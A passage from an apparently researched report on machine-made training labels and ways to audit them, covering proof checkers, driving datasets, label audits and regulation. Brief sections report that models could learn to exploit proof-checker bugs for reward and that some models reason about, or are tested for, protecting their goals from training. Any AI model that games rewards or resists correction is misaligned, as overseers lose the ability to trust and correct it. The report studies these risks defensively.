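In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of one type of definition. An independent checker, nanoda, did check that part, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof passed both the kernel and that version. De Moura reports that the team produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

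Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of a second checker. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A search with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more bugs in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These cases show that two separately written checkers often have different bugs, which makes it harder for a false proof to pass both. Because they came from a deliberate search, they do not show how often a second checker helps in everyday use.

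Lean has since added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that the rules it applies cannot lead to a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still introduce errors. The same error is unlikely to affect con-ron, a version written in another programming language.

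Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close human supervision, and con-leche later helped check the Riemann proof that Claude had found. A pass from con-leche alone would have been weak independent evidence. But Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof, and the Riemann proof also passed checkers that other people had written.

Breitner, who supervised that work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted. Training could still produce this behavior if a model came across a bug by chance, because every false proof that used the bug would earn full reward. Developers could look for this by rechecking rewarded proofs with other checkers, including some not used in training.

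### Models that reason about their own training

Some language models reason about how their outputs can affect their later training, which a terrain classifier cannot do. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety organization Apollo Research, reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how its actions in training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 for goal-guarding, which means acting to keep training from changing a model's goals.

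## Where people can still check machine-made labels

A language model that reasons about its own training is harder to check than a terrain classifier, but people can intervene at similar points in both. The table puts the nine cases under the four questions from the first section.

| Case | Who or what makes the label? | Can the student influence it? | What did people decide in advance? | What check could reveal an error? |
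|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | Lasers and a height test | No, the camera changed only the speed | Thresholds, color settings, speed cap | DARPA's route corridor, hand-labeled images, a safety driver |
| LAGR robot | Stereo vision | It affects which ground gets labels | Which shapes count as ground | 160 hand-marked frames, DARPA's courses |
| Robots that cross the ground | Speed, jolts, crashes or takeovers | It affects which ground gets labels, if it steers | How to label uncrossed ground | Hand-marked images, supervised drives |
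| Robot arms | A model that judges camera images, or a person | It determines which scenes the judge scores | What counts as success, whether to freeze the judge | Hand-labeled outcomes of early attempts |
| Waymo | A large offline model that also uses later frames | No in 2021, yes in the current system | The first human labels | Relabeled recordings, outside video, crash records |
| Tesla and comma.ai | Offline networks plus human corrections; the driver's path, later a world model | It affects which clips or scenes get labels | Upload triggers, the design of the simulator | Random samples, drives in a real car |
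| Majority voting | The model's most common answer | Yes, unless the votes are frozen | The questions and the number of samples | A few questions with known answers |
| Model-written text | A teacher model | Yes, if its own text trains later models | Filters, how much original data to keep | Records of the source, tests of the teacher |
| Self-grading | The model, a related model or a proof checker | Yes, though it cannot change a proof checker's rules | Principles, rubrics, formal statements | Expert grading, a second proof checker |

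Stanley's lasers measured the ground the same way regardless of the color model's output. When a language model's training labels come from a vote among its own answers, changes in the model can change every label. Most of the other systems fall between these two, because the student affects which examples get labeled but not how the labeler evaluates them. People can test an outside labeler once and rely on the result until conditions change, but if the student supplies the labels, they have to keep testing during training.

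### Choosing the labeler and its rule

The choice of labeling rule affects every label, so getting it right can prevent more errors than any later check. Bonilla and colleagues got much better labels from the same driven paths by changing the rule. The LAGR robot's rule about wheel slips put false obstacles on its map.

No rule can allow for a situation that its designers didn't think of, but some methods can help them think of more situations. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to a dataset to look for possible faults. "No" might lead the team to notice that the data has no pedestrians at night. For a robot that labels ground by how bumpy it is, "wrong" might lead them to consider soft mud, which gives a smooth ride until the wheels sink.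 The method takes a lot of work and relies on expert judgment, so it can still miss a hazard that none of the experts knows about.

### Supplying the first examples

A system can learn a lot from a little human teaching, as ANYmal did from two minutes of training in a wood. But it also learns the teacher's habits, as ANYmal learned its operator's habit of keeping to the path.

People also can't demonstrate everything. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the development of a road-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles. The example requires images of every viable combination of six conditions: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how hidden the sign is, and how damaged it is. Each condition has three or four levels, giving up to 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign,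 full coverage could take more than 74,000 images, but the whole collection has about 52,000. Hawkins fills some of the gaps with artificially altered images, using generative AI for rain and glare, and uses random sampling to check the generated images for accuracy.

### Auditing a sample

An audit starts with a random sample of labels. If a share r of all labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen labels include no wrong one is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

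n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Labels to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

If a reviewer checks 299 labels and finds no errors, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong. Tesla reportedly had 6 billion labels in 2021, and a set that size could still contain nearly 60 million errors.

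The arithmetic assumes that the labels are independent. The roughly 2,300 labels in Waymo's relabeling test all came from five short recordings. If the auto-labeler made mistakes only in fog and none of the five drives was foggy, the test would have found none of them. An auditor who samples from a list of labels also will not find objects that the labeler missed. Finding those requires searching whole images, which takes longer.

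**Sampling by type of situation** helps when errors cluster. Suppose 1% of a company's images show heavy snow, and the labeler is wrong on 20% of those and never wrong elsewhere. The overall error rate is 0.2%, so a random audit needs about 1,500 images for a 95% chance of including one error. An auditor who samples only the snow images needs 14. But someone must first suspect that snow is a problem, and the company has to know which images show it. The number of images to check also rises quickly with the number of types. Checking 14 images for each of the 1,728 combinations in Hawkins' example would take about 24,000.

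All these figures assume a reviewer who recognizes every wrong label. If the reviewer notices only a share q of them, the audit needs about

n ≈ 3/(r · q).

At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who notices half of the errors has to check about 600 labels to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer can't notice any of the errors, no sample is large enough. A person looking at photographs could easily miss almost every bog that looks like firm grass, and would notice nothing wrong in the number lists from the owl-loving teacher model.

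### Reviewers who accept the machine's answer

Showing reviewers the machine's label saves time but can lower q through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. To measure this bias, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

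If label reviewers caught only 20% of wrong labels, an audit for a 1% error rate would need about 1,500 labels instead of 299. This is a rough guide at best, because reading a mammogram is very different from checking a box around a car. The result still suggests that expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Some of the checks in earlier sections were open to this bias. DeepSeek gave its experts the verifier's analyses of a proof to work from, and Lee and colleagues showed their checkers GPT-5 mini's reasoning about each robot video. It would be safer for reviewers to label at least part of the sample before they see the machine's answer. A team can also add labels it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures q directly, but only for the kinds of error the team thought to include.

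### Reviewing disagreements

Reviewers can cover more data if they look only at labels that some other signal contradicts. Tesla's triggers work this way, and Yan and colleagues found wrongly recorded traffic lights by comparing the records with how cars moved. The method cannot find an error that both signals share.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors escape this way. They had several people search for unlabeled pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes with human-made labels. At least 11 people then judged whether each box contained a pedestrian. To check the new labels, the researchers examined 200 random images and estimated that about 0.5% of pedestrians were still unlabeled.

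The original labels had 896 pedestrian boxes in these images. Under the study's default settings, another 228 pedestrians had no box and 156 had a badly placed one. The share of missing or misplaced labels ranges from 18% to 49% across the study's settings, depending on which cases count, such as very small figures or people whom reviewers were unsure about. The paper reports "at least 24.6%" in its introduction and at least 18% in its conclusion. The lower figure is safer to quote, and it is still high for a dataset that researchers have used to test pedestrian detection.

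The researchers then tried to find the errors automatically. They trained two object detectors on the rest of KITTI and looked for predicted pedestrians that were missing or misplaced in the original labels. Of 330 clear errors, one detector's predictions covered 260 and missed 21%, while the other's covered 186 and missed 44%. Under looser rules that also counted pedestrians who appeared smaller in the images, up to 66% of the errors were missed. Software that ranked the predictions by how suspicious they looked could not recover these errors, because it could rank only what the detector had predicted. The detectors had also been trained on KITTI's own labels, so they may have learned to overlook the same kinds of pedestrian.

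Automatic detection was still worthwhile, because most of the methods found 150 to 200 errors and took no more human time than the quickest way of relabeling by hand. But searching only predictions with more than 95% confidence found very few errors, so a team that reviews only the cases where its model most confidently disagrees with the label would miss most of the errors the model could detect.

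Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality relabeling adds more errors to a dataset than it removes. In the quickest version of the review, 11 people answered the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?", which took about 38 seconds of work per box and introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing took 57 seconds and gave more reliable answers, although it used twice as many responses.

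Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm have automated the review further. They point out that people are slow to review auto-labels because the errors are unpredictable, and they describe a pipeline that uses other pretrained models to look for mistakes. This adds an inexpensive check, but people would still need to review a sample of the labels on which all the models agree.

### Keeping a check set

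About 200 hand-labeled examples were enough to identify the better labeling method for ANYmal, and a similar number showed when a self-trained language model had started getting worse. Sets this small cannot be relied on to reveal rare errors. By the arithmetic above, a type of mistake that affects fewer than about 1.8% of questions has a fair chance of not appearing among 170 of them.

A check set must also differ in content from the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a video whose successive frames are split between the two sets, so that a model can score well by remembering the scene. They also cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets whose training and test drives often covered the same places. Mapping models did significantly worse when researchers separated the drives by location.

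ISO/PAS 8800 lists independence among the properties of a safe dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues describe violations in which the training and test sets share frames, streets or weather. A company could avoid all of these and still use one auto-labeler for both sets. The test would then have the same weakness as Waymo's motion dataset, so independence should also cover whoever or whatever makes the labels.

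In Hawkins's road-sign example, developers use one set of test images to choose among candidate models, and people outside the development team create another set for the final check. The second set includes combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This outside check protects against developers unintentionally picking a model that happens to suit their own test. It doesn't help with facts that an image can't show, like whether Hadsell's robot could have pushed through the tall grass.

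### Limiting what the student controls

Developers can reduce the harm from wrong labels without finding them, as Stanley's team did by not using the color model for steering. Freezing a language model's votes served a similar purpose.

People can also limit which inputs a system accepts. In Hawkins' example, the software can reject images that are too dark or too noisy before they reach the sign detector, and a rejection can put the car into a safe state. The detector then only has to work in conditions that people have tested.

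None of this corrects the labeler's errors. Stanley still swerved when its laser data was faulty, and frozen votes or a frozen judge still contain any errors they had when they were frozen.

### Stopping and rolling back

In some training runs, both robot arms and self-trained language models improved and then got worse while the reward stayed high. A developer who has saved earlier versions can go back to the best one, but needs a measure of success other than the reward to identify it. Rolling back also doesn't remove text that the faulty model has already written. If other models have trained on that text, someone has to trace and test them too.

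Rules for vehicles treat retraining as a change to the product. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a clause on retraining, re-validation, re-approval and redeployment. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes a document on AI in automotive safety systems that takes a similar approach. Under that approach, regulated safety systems do not learn in the field, and a retrained model is a new version that needs new validation and a controlled software update.

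Stanley continuously updated its color model of the road, and ANYmal trains while it walks, so both methods would need changes to fit this approach. The delay lets people test each version before it reaches the road, but it also means that a car keeps a known error until the next update.

### Investigating incidents

People discover some errors only when something goes wrong, as with the flaw in comma.ai's simulator, which showed up once the company's models steered a real car. In a *fault tree analysis*, another method that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, engineers start from a failure such as a collision with a pedestrian and work back to possible causes, such as too few pedestrians in the training data. To trace the failure to a particular label, they need records of which labeler version and which data each model used.

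Investigations happen after a failure and are biased toward errors that people notice. An error that only causes needless detours, for example, may never lead to an incident. Because crashes are rare, reports of near misses and odd behavior can reveal some errors that crash investigations miss.

### What laws and standards require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating labels directly. It requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Providers must also manage how they prepare the data, including annotation and labeling. The article does not distinguish human labels from machine-made ones. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use and override or stop it, and it mentions automation bias. But it concerns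 the finished system, so a provider could comply without anyone having looked at a training label.

Neither article applies yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Chapter III's requirements for high-risk systems, which include both articles, will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Screening job applicants is one such use. For high-risk AI built into products, the requirements will apply from August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish to have technical standards ready first.

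Even then, the two articles will not directly cover most of the systems compared here. Cars come under separate EU vehicle-approval law, and the Act only requires the European Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when adding to that law. The articles cover a language model if it is part of a high-risk system, not simply because it trained on its own answers.

ISO/PAS 8800 goes into more detail about data. According to Hawkins, a company has to plan the whole life of a dataset, analyze how flaws in it could make the AI unsafe, set requirements to prevent or reduce those flaws, and link these to the AI's safety requirements. In the road-sign example, the label accuracy requirement is that each box contains the entire sign. Trained staff make the labels, mostly by hand, and a random sample is checked. Hawkins does not give a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so a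 company following the example would have to work out both.

UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use. The current edition dates from March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Its scope, as quoted by GlobalSpec, includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including machine-learning training data. But UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. A company that relies on auto-labels would need to argue that they are good enough, and the strength of that argument would depend on audits like those described above.

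The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules also rely on a safety case instead of fixed tests. They cover systems that do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and leave out driver assistance (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The rules therefore exclude products like openpilot, which need a supervising driver.

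The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two vehicle agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The United States belongs only to the agreement under which each country decides how to write the rules into its own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, lists the main parts of the draft version for that agreement: requirements for driving, the manufacturer's safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after release. None of the listed parts deals specifically with training labels.

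Officials may also find it hard to judge the labels behind a safety case. According to a proposal for a UN working group, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*). In September 2025, WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, proposed guidance on assessing the datasets used in automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, 2025). Until authorities have such guidance, manufacturers will largely decide how many labels people check and who checks them.
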